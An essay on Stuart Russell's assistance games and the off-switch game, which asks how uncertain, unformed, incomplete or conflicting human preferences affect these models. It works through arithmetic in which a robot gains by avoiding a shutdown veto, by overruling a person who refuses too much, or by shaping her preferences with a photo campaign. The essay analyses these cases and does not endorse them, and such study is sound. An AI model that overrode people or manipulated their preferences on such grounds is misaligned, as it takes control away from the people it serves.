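# People Without Stable or Known Preferences as a Problem for AI Alignment

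## What an assistance game assumes about the person it assists

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems, including those more capable than the people they serve, to act as people want. One well-known proposal comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers should stop writing goals into machines. He says they should instead build machines that have to find out what people prefer, mainly by watching what people do.

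The proposal assumes that people have preferences to discover. But people are often unsure what they want, judge the same experience in conflicting ways, and change over time. Russell leaves these difficulties to chapter 9 of the book, after presenting the mathematics they bear on in chapter 8.

### Three principles in place of a fixed objective

Most AI design starts with a written objective, such as winning a game or maximising a reward. Designers leave things out of the objective, but a capable machine optimises it anyway. Russell imagines a domestic robot that has to feed hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. It might cook the family cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. A machine with a fixed goal also has a reason to stop people from interfering, since it can achieve very little once it is switched off. Prohibitions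 are a weak remedy, because a robot told to fetch coffee and leave its off-switch working could still keep people away from the switch by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas.

On page 173 Russell puts three principles in place of the fixed objective:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

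An assistance game makes a machine safer by leaving it uncertain about the preferences it is trying to satisfy. If a person shouts "stop", an uncertain machine can treat the shout as evidence about those preferences, whereas a machine that is sure of its goal would learn nothing about that goal from it. The machine's aim is still fixed in a sense, but its content now depends on the person's preferences, so a good deal depends on what the person is like.

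Russell uses "preference" to mean a person's ranking of the lives they might lead, which is much broader than a choice or a request. If someone could watch two films, each showing one of those lives in full detail, their preference would be their judgment that one life is better or that neither is. The ranking covers everything the person might care about, however far in the future.

There are good reasons to define preferences so broadly. People choose badly. Russell points out on page 26 that they cannot even find the right moves in chess, and life is a harder problem. If preferences were simply choices, every mistake would count as a preference, and a machine designed to help people would help them make mistakes. Requests are also an imperfect guide to preferences. In Russell's example, a person named Harriet stops at a desert gas station and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station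 has none, so a Robbie that takes the order literally goes to a town two hundred miles away and returns ten days later. A better Robbie treats the order as evidence of what Harriet wants and believes. She probably wants coffee and probably believes there is some nearby at a normal price. She may only want something to wake her up, in which case a cola would do.

Choices and orders are therefore clues to the ranking. Russell still links preferences to behaviour, because he thinks it is probably meaningless to say someone has a preference that could never affect any choice, actual or hypothetical. Nobody has ever watched the two films, so it is an assumption that an adult could rank them. Russell finds this assumption reasonable for "roughly consistent preferences". As a fallback, he says that to avoid catastrophe, it is enough that people can recognise a catastrophic future when they see one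 spelled out. This is easier to believe, but while it would help a machine know what to avoid, it would give little guidance in choosing between two decent lives.

### From watching a person to playing a game with her

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward signal and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, working out what someone values from how they behave. The observer begins with a prior, a spread of probability over the values the person might have, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

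P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

Suppose Harriet accepts the window seat an airline gives her and never opens the seat map. Someone who cared a lot about aisle seats would probably have looked, so Robbie shifts probability towards indifference or a liking for windows. Everything Robbie learns this way depends on the term P(behaviour | values), which is a model of how Harriet's values affect what she does. The usual model treats her as noisily optimal, meaning that she knows what is best for her and usually chooses it, with occasional random mistakes that are rarer the worse their consequences.

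This is not yet a theory of assistance, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. A robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning should not end up wanting coffee. And the method treats the person as if she were alone, when someone who knows a robot is learning from her will slow down, explain and point out mistakes. Their answer was a two-player game, which Russell's book calls an assistance game. It runs as follows:

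- A random draw sets the starting state of the world and a parameter, θ, which fixes how much the person values every outcome. Both players know the odds of the draw. Only the person sees θ.
- At each step both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and θ.
- The world moves to a new state and the players go again. θ stays as it was.

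The shared payoff gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, so designers don't have to program in either behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

Russell's paperclip game shows how this teaching works. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and then Robbie makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The value of a paperclip to Harriet is θ, and a paperclip and a staple together are always worth $1 to her. Suppose she values paperclips at 45¢ and staples at 55¢. If she were working alone, she would make two staples. But Robbie would respond by making 90 more, and 92 staples are worth $50.60 to her. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the 51 pairs are worth $51. So she makes one of each. In equilibrium, this is how she signals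 to Robbie that she has little preference between them. She can send this signal because she knows that she values paperclips at 45¢.

### The off-switch calculation

Most of Russell's argument rests on a result about whether a machine will let someone switch it off. In the version on pages 197 to 199, Robbie could book Harriet into an expensive hotel. He does not know what the booking would be worth to her, net of the price, and considers any value from −40 to +60 equally likely.

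If Robbie books at once, the expected value is the middle of that range, +10. If he drops the plan, it is 0. He can also tell Harriet the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch him off. There is a 40% chance that the hotel has negative value for her, in which case she stops him and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that she likes it, with an average value of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18, so Robbie prefers to wait. This is 8 points more than booking at once because Harriet stops him from booking the hotels she would dislike, which have an average value of −20 and a 40% chance of coming up.

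The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If u is the value of the plan and P(u) is Robbie's prior over that value, then acting at once is worth the integral of u·P(u) over the whole range, and waiting is worth the same integral with the negative part set to zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever Robbie assigns any probability to Harriet disliking the plan. If he is certain of her preferences, he gains nothing by waiting.

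The argument still holds if the person makes some mistakes. Suppose, using the hotel figures, that Harriet makes the wrong call a fixed share e of the time, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, which is more than +10 as long as e is below about 31%. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a noisily rational person and finds a similar trade-off, that the more erratic she is, the more uncertain the robot must be before it defers. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality will leave its off-switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

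### Three assumptions about Harriet

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in the off-switch paper that the machine's deference depends on both its own uncertainty and the assumption that the person is effective at choosing in line with her preferences. That assumption consists of three claims about Harriet.

The model assumes that Harriet knows her own preferences, θ. Russell acknowledges this on page 197 with "or so we assume, in this simple case". Waiting for her decision is worth +18 only if she vetoes the bad hotels and accepts the good ones. If she has no idea whether she would like the hotel and decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth half of the +10 Robbie expects from booking immediately, so he should book without asking. This problem differs from noise, because a noisily optimal Harriet makes errors around a value she does have, and an observer can average them out over many choices.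 If she has never tried something, as with the durian fruit in Russell's example, she may have no value for that average to approach. In an endnote on page 317, Russell suggests that perhaps the next elaboration of the model is a Harriet who does not yet know her own preferences, or has not yet formed them.

Relaxing the assumption that the person acts rationally does not by itself remove the assumption that she knows her own preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the rationality requirement, but its method relies on her being "a full information agent".

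The game also assumes that the person's choices reflect one consistent set of preferences, θ. Russell's counterexample is someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. No assignment of values to the three pizzas fits her preferences, and whichever one she gets, she would rather have another. Russell replies (p. 27) that a robot can satisfy the consistent part of her preferences, such as preferring any pizza to none, and that nothing can be done about the rest.

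A machine may not detect that it is wrong about which values of θ are possible. If Robbie is sure that Harriet values paperclips at between 25¢ and 75¢, and the truth is 12¢, he becomes certain of 25¢ and treats her contrary choices as errors. A wider prior can fix this. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that an assistance game can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has but not about whether she has one. This seems right about the formalism, because Robbie spreads all his probability over candidate values of θ and leaves none for the possibility that no θ describes her. How much this matters depends on how much of a person's preferences are consistent, which is a question for experiments like the cold-water study that Russell takes from psychology.

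Finally, θ must stay fixed, or at least Robbie must not change it. Suppose a week of sending Harriet photographs of the hotel would raise its value to her by 40 points, whatever value she started with. The range would then run from 0 to +100, she would never veto, and the booking would be worth +50 on average. Judged by Harriet's preferences next week, the campaign beats asking her today by 32 points. The original game avoids this problem by assuming that θ is static, which is clearly doubtful for a social-media feed that may change its users' preferences.

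*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, allows a different θ in every round, but the whole sequence must be set before play begins. Under that condition, the paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight.

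They also prove that the condition is necessary. In their example, the person has one of three possible preferences but only two signals to convey it, and the pair earns a point when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. In hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds. An adversary who picks each preference in response to the play so far can hold the pair to half. Their regret, the reward they lose by not using that code throughout, therefore grows by at least a sixth of a point per round. This is a worst case, since real preferences aren't chosen to make the pair fail, but the guarantee for changing preferences doesn't hold once the interaction itself changes them.

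### The same person in current work

Recent systems mostly still assume, as in 2016, that Harriet knows her own objective. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state that the objective is known to the human and unknown to the robot. In their block-building example, a person has one of two shapes in mind. If a robot using standard inverse inference initially gives the right shape a probability of less than one third, it can build the wrong one whatever she does. If it assumes she is choosing her moves to inform it, it can identify the right shape after one move. This striking improvement comes from relying more heavily on the assumption that she knows which shape she wants.

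*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model assistants, where θ is now a plain-language description of the user's intent. For realism, the tests use simulated users that differ from the assistant's internal model of the user. Every user still has an intent in both that model and the formal game.

The most ambitious test so far is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures they want. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved its partner around 65 actions. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

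Laidlaw and colleagues call an accurate model of the human essential, and their results support this. Simulated people who only maximised reward, including one built to approximate the noisily optimal person, predicted real players badly. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. The models that produced the best assistants combined imitation of real players with planning. But the players they imitated could see the finished house, which the researchers had laid over the game as a transparent blueprint, so they always knew what they were building even though it was hard to predict how they would build it.

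## The durian: a person who does not know what they like

Durian is a tropical fruit that people tend to either love or hate. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace ranked its flavour above that of every other fruit, while other people compare it to sewage and stale vomit. Stuart Russell avoided eating any before *Human Compatible* came out, so that he could truthfully say (p. 236) that he did not know whether he would like it. He adds that many people are in the same position about future careers, life partners and retirement.

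In the basic assistance game Harriet sees θ before play begins. A Harriet who has never tasted durian can't see that part of it.

### Why someone may be unable to say what they prefer

Russell gives several reasons for this kind of uncertainty, and they call for different kinds of help.

- **Missing facts about one's own tastes.** Thinking harder won't tell Harriet whether she likes durian. She can find out by tasting some, or get a hint by comparing her DNA with that of people who love or hate it.
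- **Limits of computation.** A player looking at two positions in the board game Go may not know which she prefers, because she cannot work out where each one leads. She knows what she wants, which is to win, so a machine that reads the board better could simply tell her.
- **Options too vaguely described to rank.** A careers adviser asks Alice, who is about to leave school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. Alice doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust, how she would make the best of either job, or whether the local mine will stay open.

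Cases like Alice's are one reason why Russell defines preferences over whole lives.

Harriet can also be sure of what she likes and be wrong. She may avoid durian for years, convinced that she hates it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she loves it. Robbie therefore has to allow that some of her choices may rest on prejudice or fear of the unknown.

Russell concludes that a person's uncertainty about her own preferences causes no particular problem for his approach (p. 237). Robbie can model what Harriet doesn't know about herself, and he may know more than she does. If her genes strongly predispose her to despise durian, he can be nearly certain that she will hate it while she has no idea.

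### Can anyone weigh an experience they have never had?

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the standard theory of rational choice fails under this kind of uncertainty. That theory tells people to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. According to Villiger's reconstruction of the argument in *Transformative Experience* (2024), Paul holds that people value an outcome partly by imagining what it would be like for them. Nobody can do this for a kind of experience they have never had, so they have no value to use in the calculation.

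In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Richard Pettigrew (2015) replies that a person can treat her own tastes as one more unknown fact about the world. She lists the values the experience might have for her, gives each a probability and takes the weighted average. To do this, she needs to know how good or bad eating durian might turn out to be for her, but not what it tastes like.

Suppose durian is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to Harriet, and a familiar fruit is worth +3. For a single meal, durian has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so she should eat the familiar fruit. If she has ten meals, she can try durian at the first and then stick with whichever fruit is better. The first meal is worth 2 on average. Each of the other nine is worth 10 if she turns out to like durian and 3 if she doesn't, which averages 6.5. The total is 2 + 9 × 6.5 = 60.5, compared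 with 30 for ten familiar meals.

These figures assume a 50% chance that Harriet likes durian. Over ten meals, trying it is worthwhile as long as the chance is above about 11%, so a very rough guess is enough when she can sample with little loss and change her mind. For a single meal the chance has to be above 56%, so the decision depends on the guess when she has only one irreversible choice.

Paul's objection is strongest for irreversible choices, and she accepts that food is an easy case. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) includes new foods among the trivial experiences that people can try and then forget about. Her main example is having a first child, which nobody can try occasionally the way they can try a new food. Having a child may also change what the parent values, which is a separate difficulty. When Russell extends the durian example to careers and life partners,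 he therefore moves from the cases where averaging works best to those where it is most fragile.

For such choices, a person has to base her probabilities largely on evidence from other people. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend this with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul objects that a person who decides this way is not choosing authentically, because she is using other people's values. Pettigrew answers that she consults those values to find out about herself. If 70% of people in a survey value being a parent highly, she may put her own chance of valuing it highly at 70%, but she would abandon that figure if she learned that the respondents differ from her in everything else they value.

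Pettigrew seems right that this is not mere deference. But his example also raises a practical problem, which Sarah Moss develops in an argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Harriet can learn little from a statistic about parents in general if she belongs to a subgroup that reacts differently, and she may be unable to tell whether she does. Robbie could have far more data than any survey and still face this problem.

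Some evidence goes against the idea that new experiences are special. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

Robbie can also avoid part of Paul's challenge, because he can estimate how Harriet will react to durian without imagining its taste. The demand for authenticity applies to the person whose life it is, so Robbie has a reason to inform Harriet about a decision like parenthood and leave it to her, even if his forecast is better than hers.

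### When Harriet's veto is also a guess

In the off-switch game, booking the hotel at once is worth +10, and waiting for Harriet's decision is worth more only if she decides wrongly less than about 31% of the time. Russell does not calculate this threshold, and what follows also extends his numbers.

A person who misjudges her own tastes can go wrong in two directions, with very different effects. Let f be the chance that she refuses a hotel she would have liked, and g the chance that she accepts one she would have hated. Waiting is then worth

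18(1 − f) − 8g.

If Harriet's only fault is accepting too much, waiting never does worse than booking at once, because even if she accepts everything, she gets the same +10. If her only fault is refusing too much, Robbie should stop deferring once f passes 44%, and waiting is worth nothing if she turns down everything unfamiliar.

So by this calculation, Robbie should overrule someone who hates durian but has never tasted it. Russell suggests that Robbie instead tactfully point out that she may be mistaken. The same calculation supports this if it works. If information about the hotel cuts Harriet's error rate in both directions from 40% to 10%, the value of waiting rises from 7.6 to 15.4, which is better than booking without her. But Robbie first has to work out whether Harriet dislikes durian or is only afraid of it, and she would leave it on the plate in either case.

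### Helping someone who is still learning

Russell says algorithms already exist for a Harriet who is learning her own preferences, and his endnote cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's model there are several options, each with an average reward that Harriet doesn't know. In each round she suggests an option, Robbie chooses that one or another, and she experiences the reward. Robbie sees her suggestions but never her rewards.

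If Harriet were noisily optimal, Robbie could simply choose whatever she had suggested most often. Her occasional mistakes would average out, and the total expected loss would stay finite however long they played. If Harriet is still learning what she likes, this policy can fail permanently. Suppose she always suggests the fruit that has been best on average so far, and her first durian is bad. She goes back to the familiar fruit. Once Robbie is serving it too, she gets no new evidence about durian, so she keeps suggesting the familiar fruit, and each suggestion makes Robbie's record look more conclusive. They never return to durian, even if she would have loved most durians.

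Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen and that a robot can prevent it. As long as Harriet suggests the option with the best record more often than any other, Robbie can usually follow her most frequent suggestion. He must also keep trying every option occasionally, but less and less often. In the long run, they settle on the best option.

They then simulated four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the learner, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped, compared with the learner acting alone.

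| Simulated learner | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes a noisily optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: picks the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| UCL: favours promising options it is still unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
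| Gittins index: close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five simulated learners did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew their preferences than with no robot. The exception was UCL (upper credible limit), which is important because researchers have used it to model how people behave in such tasks. If people learn as UCL does, a robot that ignored their learning would lose some of the possible benefit but do no harm. The simulation can't show whether they do, because every "human" in it was a short program.

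Robbie also needs to know how Harriet learns. The ε-greedy learner lost about 2.2 points when Robbie expected Thompson sampling or UCL. How easily Robbie could infer her preferences from her choices mattered more than how well she learned. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone on her own, but each of her suggestions shows Robbie whether she liked the last thing she got. With Robbie's help, it did almost as well as the best unaided learner.

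Watching a learner can be more informative than watching an expert. Someone who already knows her favourite fruit eats only that, so Robbie never finds out how much less she likes the others. A learner tries several, and she drops a terrible option quickly and a slightly inferior one slowly. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to work out the value of each option from the learner's choices alone, provided that the value of one option and her method of learning are known.

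They also prove that the error in estimating an option shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of times Harriet tries it, so if she gives up on durian after one bite, Robbie has little evidence of how much she likes it. Some learners' choices reveal nothing about how much they like each option. For example, if Harriet samples at random for a fixed period and then commits to her favourite, her choices show only which option she liked best.

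### Shoppers who don't know what to ask for

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) take up this problem for language-model assistants in *Beyond expert users*. They point out that someone buying her first hiking boots cannot answer a question about lug depth, the depth of the tread, if she has never heard of it. They sort product features by what a buyer needs before she can form a view. A question is enough for price, but she may need to see examples of a neckline or have a type of fabric explained.

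In a study of 25 people imagining shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who start out with few formed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it instead had five turns of conversation with such a user, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models got above 56% in fashion, films or books. The assistants mostly searched well, but they failed to teach users enough to recognise the right item, and some of their reports left out the features that would have identified it.

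This Harriet is much more realistic than the one in the original game, but she still has a θ, because each simulated user has a target item from the start and the conversation only uncovers it. The sweater study cannot show that real shoppers also have a preference from the start, because it counted any written answer as a preference. Some participants may have discovered a taste they already had, while others may have made one up on the spot.

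### Is there always an answer to find?

Russell's case depends on there being a fact about which of two future lives Harriet would prefer, even if she does not know it. He writes that "there is an answer to the actual question" (p. 237), just as there is an answer to whether she will like durian when she tries it.

The durian example makes this premise look safer than it is. Tasting durian produces a fairly simple reaction, but Alice's two careers differ in pay, danger, the people she would work with and much else. She might know all about both and still prefer neither, without necessarily valuing them equally. If she did value them equally, an extra $500 a year for the librarian job would make her prefer it. If the raise leaves her as torn as before, her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor ranks them equally.

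A machine that confuses the two can do damage. Suppose Alice has the librarian job with the raise. Robbie treats her lack of preference as a tie and moves her to the mine, then later back to the library without the raise. She had no objection to either move but is now $500 a year worse off.

Developers usually align language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them decline to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the machine, since she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In the off-switch game, the robot defers less to a person who seems erratic, so Alice could lose some of her control over Robbie without having made a mistake.

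Their remedy is to let people keep both options and to have the machine learn several utility functions for one person. The person then rejects an option only if another scores higher on every function. In a simulation, 100 such choices were enough to recover two hidden utility functions, up to changes that don't affect the choices. Robbie can therefore learn from someone with incomplete preferences, but he has no single quantity to maximise. When neither career scores higher on every function, what he has learned doesn't determine which one to pursue.

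Ordinary observation may not reveal which situation he is in. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when a choice is hard because a person has no preference, behavioural data cannot show what she values. A better-designed question might help. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) proposes an experiment in which people can select as many items from a menu as they like. Anyone who selects them all gets one at random and keeps all their starting money, so a truly indifferent person loses nothing by saying so.

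Russell could reply that Alice is torn only because she hasn't watched the two films of her future, and that she would prefer one if she did. This is plausible for many everyday hesitations, and no experiment can rule it out for choices between whole lives. But people can give conflicting answers even when they can see both options in full. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites a study in which 48% of people favoured one option when asked to choose directly, but only 12% favoured it when asked to adjust one of the options until it was as good as the other. Either many of them had no settled preference between the two, or the way of asking helped to create one.

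## The cold-water experiment: a person whose judgements conflict

On pages 238 to 240 of *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses people who, unlike those who have never tasted durian, have just experienced both of their options. They still choose the one that hurt them for longer. The case comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the students kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Nobody told the students how the trials differed. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the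 first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a replication. Russell's "great majority" slightly overstates this, since about three in ten chose the short one. The researchers replaced two students who gave inconsistent answers about which trial they would repeat, so the published figure excludes the people with the least settled preferences.

The students recorded their discomfort on a dial running from 0 to 14. Average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly between the two trials, so the milder ending seems to explain the preference for the long one.

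Kahneman later described this as a conflict between an experiencing self, which feels each moment as it passes, and a remembering self, which looks back and decides what to do next. According to his peak-end rule, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The 1993 paper gives an example with two series of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. People in an earlier study judged the longer series much less bad.

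| Way of scoring the discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ratings | 15 | 19 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of the worst and last ratings | 8 | 6 |

The longer series is worse only if the ratings are added up. A plain average favours it, as the peak-end rule does, so the selves still conflict even if the peak-end rule isn't exactly right, as long as people neglect duration.

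Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports any special role for peaks and ends. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found that peaks and ends correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations. The plain average correlated about as strongly, and the effect of duration was close to zero.

Peaks and ends tend to be high when the average is high, so a study has to separate their effects from that of the average. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,889 people who reported their mood several times a day for about four weeks. Peaks and ends still had a disproportionate influence on how happy people later said they had been, but the size of that influence depended on how the researchers worded the question. The effect may also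 be weaker outside the laboratory. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites work in which it faded between three and seven weeks after the event, and a study of ordinary days in which people largely ignored the endings.

### A mistake, or what people want?

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse, and that this principle has the force of logic. Most of the students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Fifteen of the 32 did not report that it had lasted longer. No student mentioned any advantage that would justify the extra pain, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have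 kept their hand in the water.

But Kahneman also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell takes up this second reading, arguing that if Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because a secret meter recorded more total pleasure from it. He adds that no law requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Mathematicians adopted sums of rewards for convenience and worked out the justifications later.

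Russell's example is a choice between two sequences of pleasure, [10, 10, 10, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 40, 0, 0]. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, yet Harriet may prefer the second. She might care most about the best moment, and she can enjoy the memory of a single wonderful afternoon for years.

This is a good argument against making everyone maximise a sum, but it doesn't by itself defend the students. Someone who cares only about the best moment of an experience never thinks it worse for having an extra pleasant moment, whereas the students preferred an experience with an extra unpleasant one. To defend that choice, Russell needs the point about memory, that a milder recollection might be worth 30 more seconds of discomfort. A person could reasonably make that trade, but the students' false beliefs suggest that most of them were not making it.

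Russell's test of the two films doesn't settle the matter either. Harriet would have to compare the films from memory, so she would be relying on the remembering self, whose judgement is one of the two in conflict.

Doctors face a practical version of this problem. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) draws on Kahneman's work to ask whether they should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors left the tip of the instrument still for a short time at the end of some patients' colonoscopies. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another, which could help doctors catch cancer early.

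Armitage argues that doing this secretly is wrong, because patients cannot refuse something they don't know about. But asking them might produce conflicting answers. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. They concluded that it may be unclear which preference should have authority. A robot scheduling Harriet's colonoscopy would have to act on one of these preferences.

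### Lee Sedol's losing moves

Robbie learns what Harriet values from what she does, so he has to know which of her actions are mistakes. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo. Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed defeat, and AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. Lee wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, so it would be wrong to infer from such moves that he wanted to lose (p. 232).

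The inference is easy because everyone knows the aim of Go, but in the cold-water experiment the aim itself is in dispute. Russell concludes that machines need to understand how people think, including their limited foresight, habits and emotions. If Harriet slaps ten-year-old Alice in a rage, Robbie should usually attribute the slap to anger and a loss of self-control rather than conclude that Harriet enjoys hurting her.

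Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and blunders. Her behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). Robbie sees π and has to work out both p and R.

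There are always many possible explanations for a choice. Suppose Harriet chooses the long trial. Each row below gives one explanation, but these explanations call for very different kinds of help.

| What Harriet values | How she chooses | What Robbie should arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Less total pain | By memory, which misleads her | The short trial |
| A better memory | Well | The long trial |
| More total pain | By picking what her memory suggests would suit someone with the opposite values | As much pain as possible |
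| Nothing | In the same way whatever she valued | Anything |

The third row reverses both the values and the planning in the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), so the person in the third row behaves exactly like the person in the first. Offering Harriet the towel after 60 seconds would not settle which of the first two rows is correct. Refusing it would suggest that she wanted the better memory, but Robbie could keep either explanation by changing his account of how she chooses.

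Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because their proof already assumes that Robbie can predict what Harriet would do in every situation, including what she would say if he asked. Whatever Robbie does, some reward function compatible with all his evidence makes his regret at least half the largest regret possible.

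Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code. A program for any pair that fits Harriet is therefore nearly a program for her behaviour, and it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
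2. Some absurd pairs come close to this limit. One has a planner that produces Harriet's behaviour whatever she values, as in the last row of the table. Another has a reward function that gives her 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational.
3. A sensible account has to describe her biases as well as her behaviour, so it is longer. Its mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

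Occam's razor therefore favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one and hardly distinguishes the sensible one from its opposite. This part of the result is less rigorous than the proof that many solutions exist, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is short, but nobody has a principled way to pick that language without already knowing the answer.

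### What minimal rationality settles

Russell replies that the chess champion Garry Kasparov's record would also fit a man who wanted to lose but was very bad at losing, and nobody takes that explanation seriously. If we say people have preferences, we are assuming that their actions tend to serve those preferences, at least to some extent. Russell thinks this assumption of minimal rationality is enough to make it possible to infer preferences from behaviour.

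Assuming minimal rationality rules out the mirror image, because a Kasparov who wanted to lose would have to be wrong at every move with superhuman precision, and nothing in human psychology works like that. It also rules out a Harriet who values nothing. But this supports Armstrong and Mindermann more than it refutes them. They argue that a machine needs some assumption about people that it can't derive from observing them, and minimal rationality is such an assumption.

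The assumption also doesn't settle the cold-water dispute. Harriet is minimally rational whether she wants less pain and misremembers or wants the better memory. To choose between these explanations, Robbie needs a much more detailed theory of which mental processes express what she values and which distort it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that because people often agree about when someone is being irrational, they must share assumptions that a machine could use to build one. This would work well for Lee Sedol's losing moves but is less promising for the cold-water experiment, on which Kahneman himself held two views.

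### Is there a rational person inside?

Russell and his critics have so far been arguing about how to find Harriet's true reward function. Some behavioural economists and psychologists doubt that there is always one to find. They argue that people often have constructed preferences, which they form while answering a question and which therefore depend on how it is asked.

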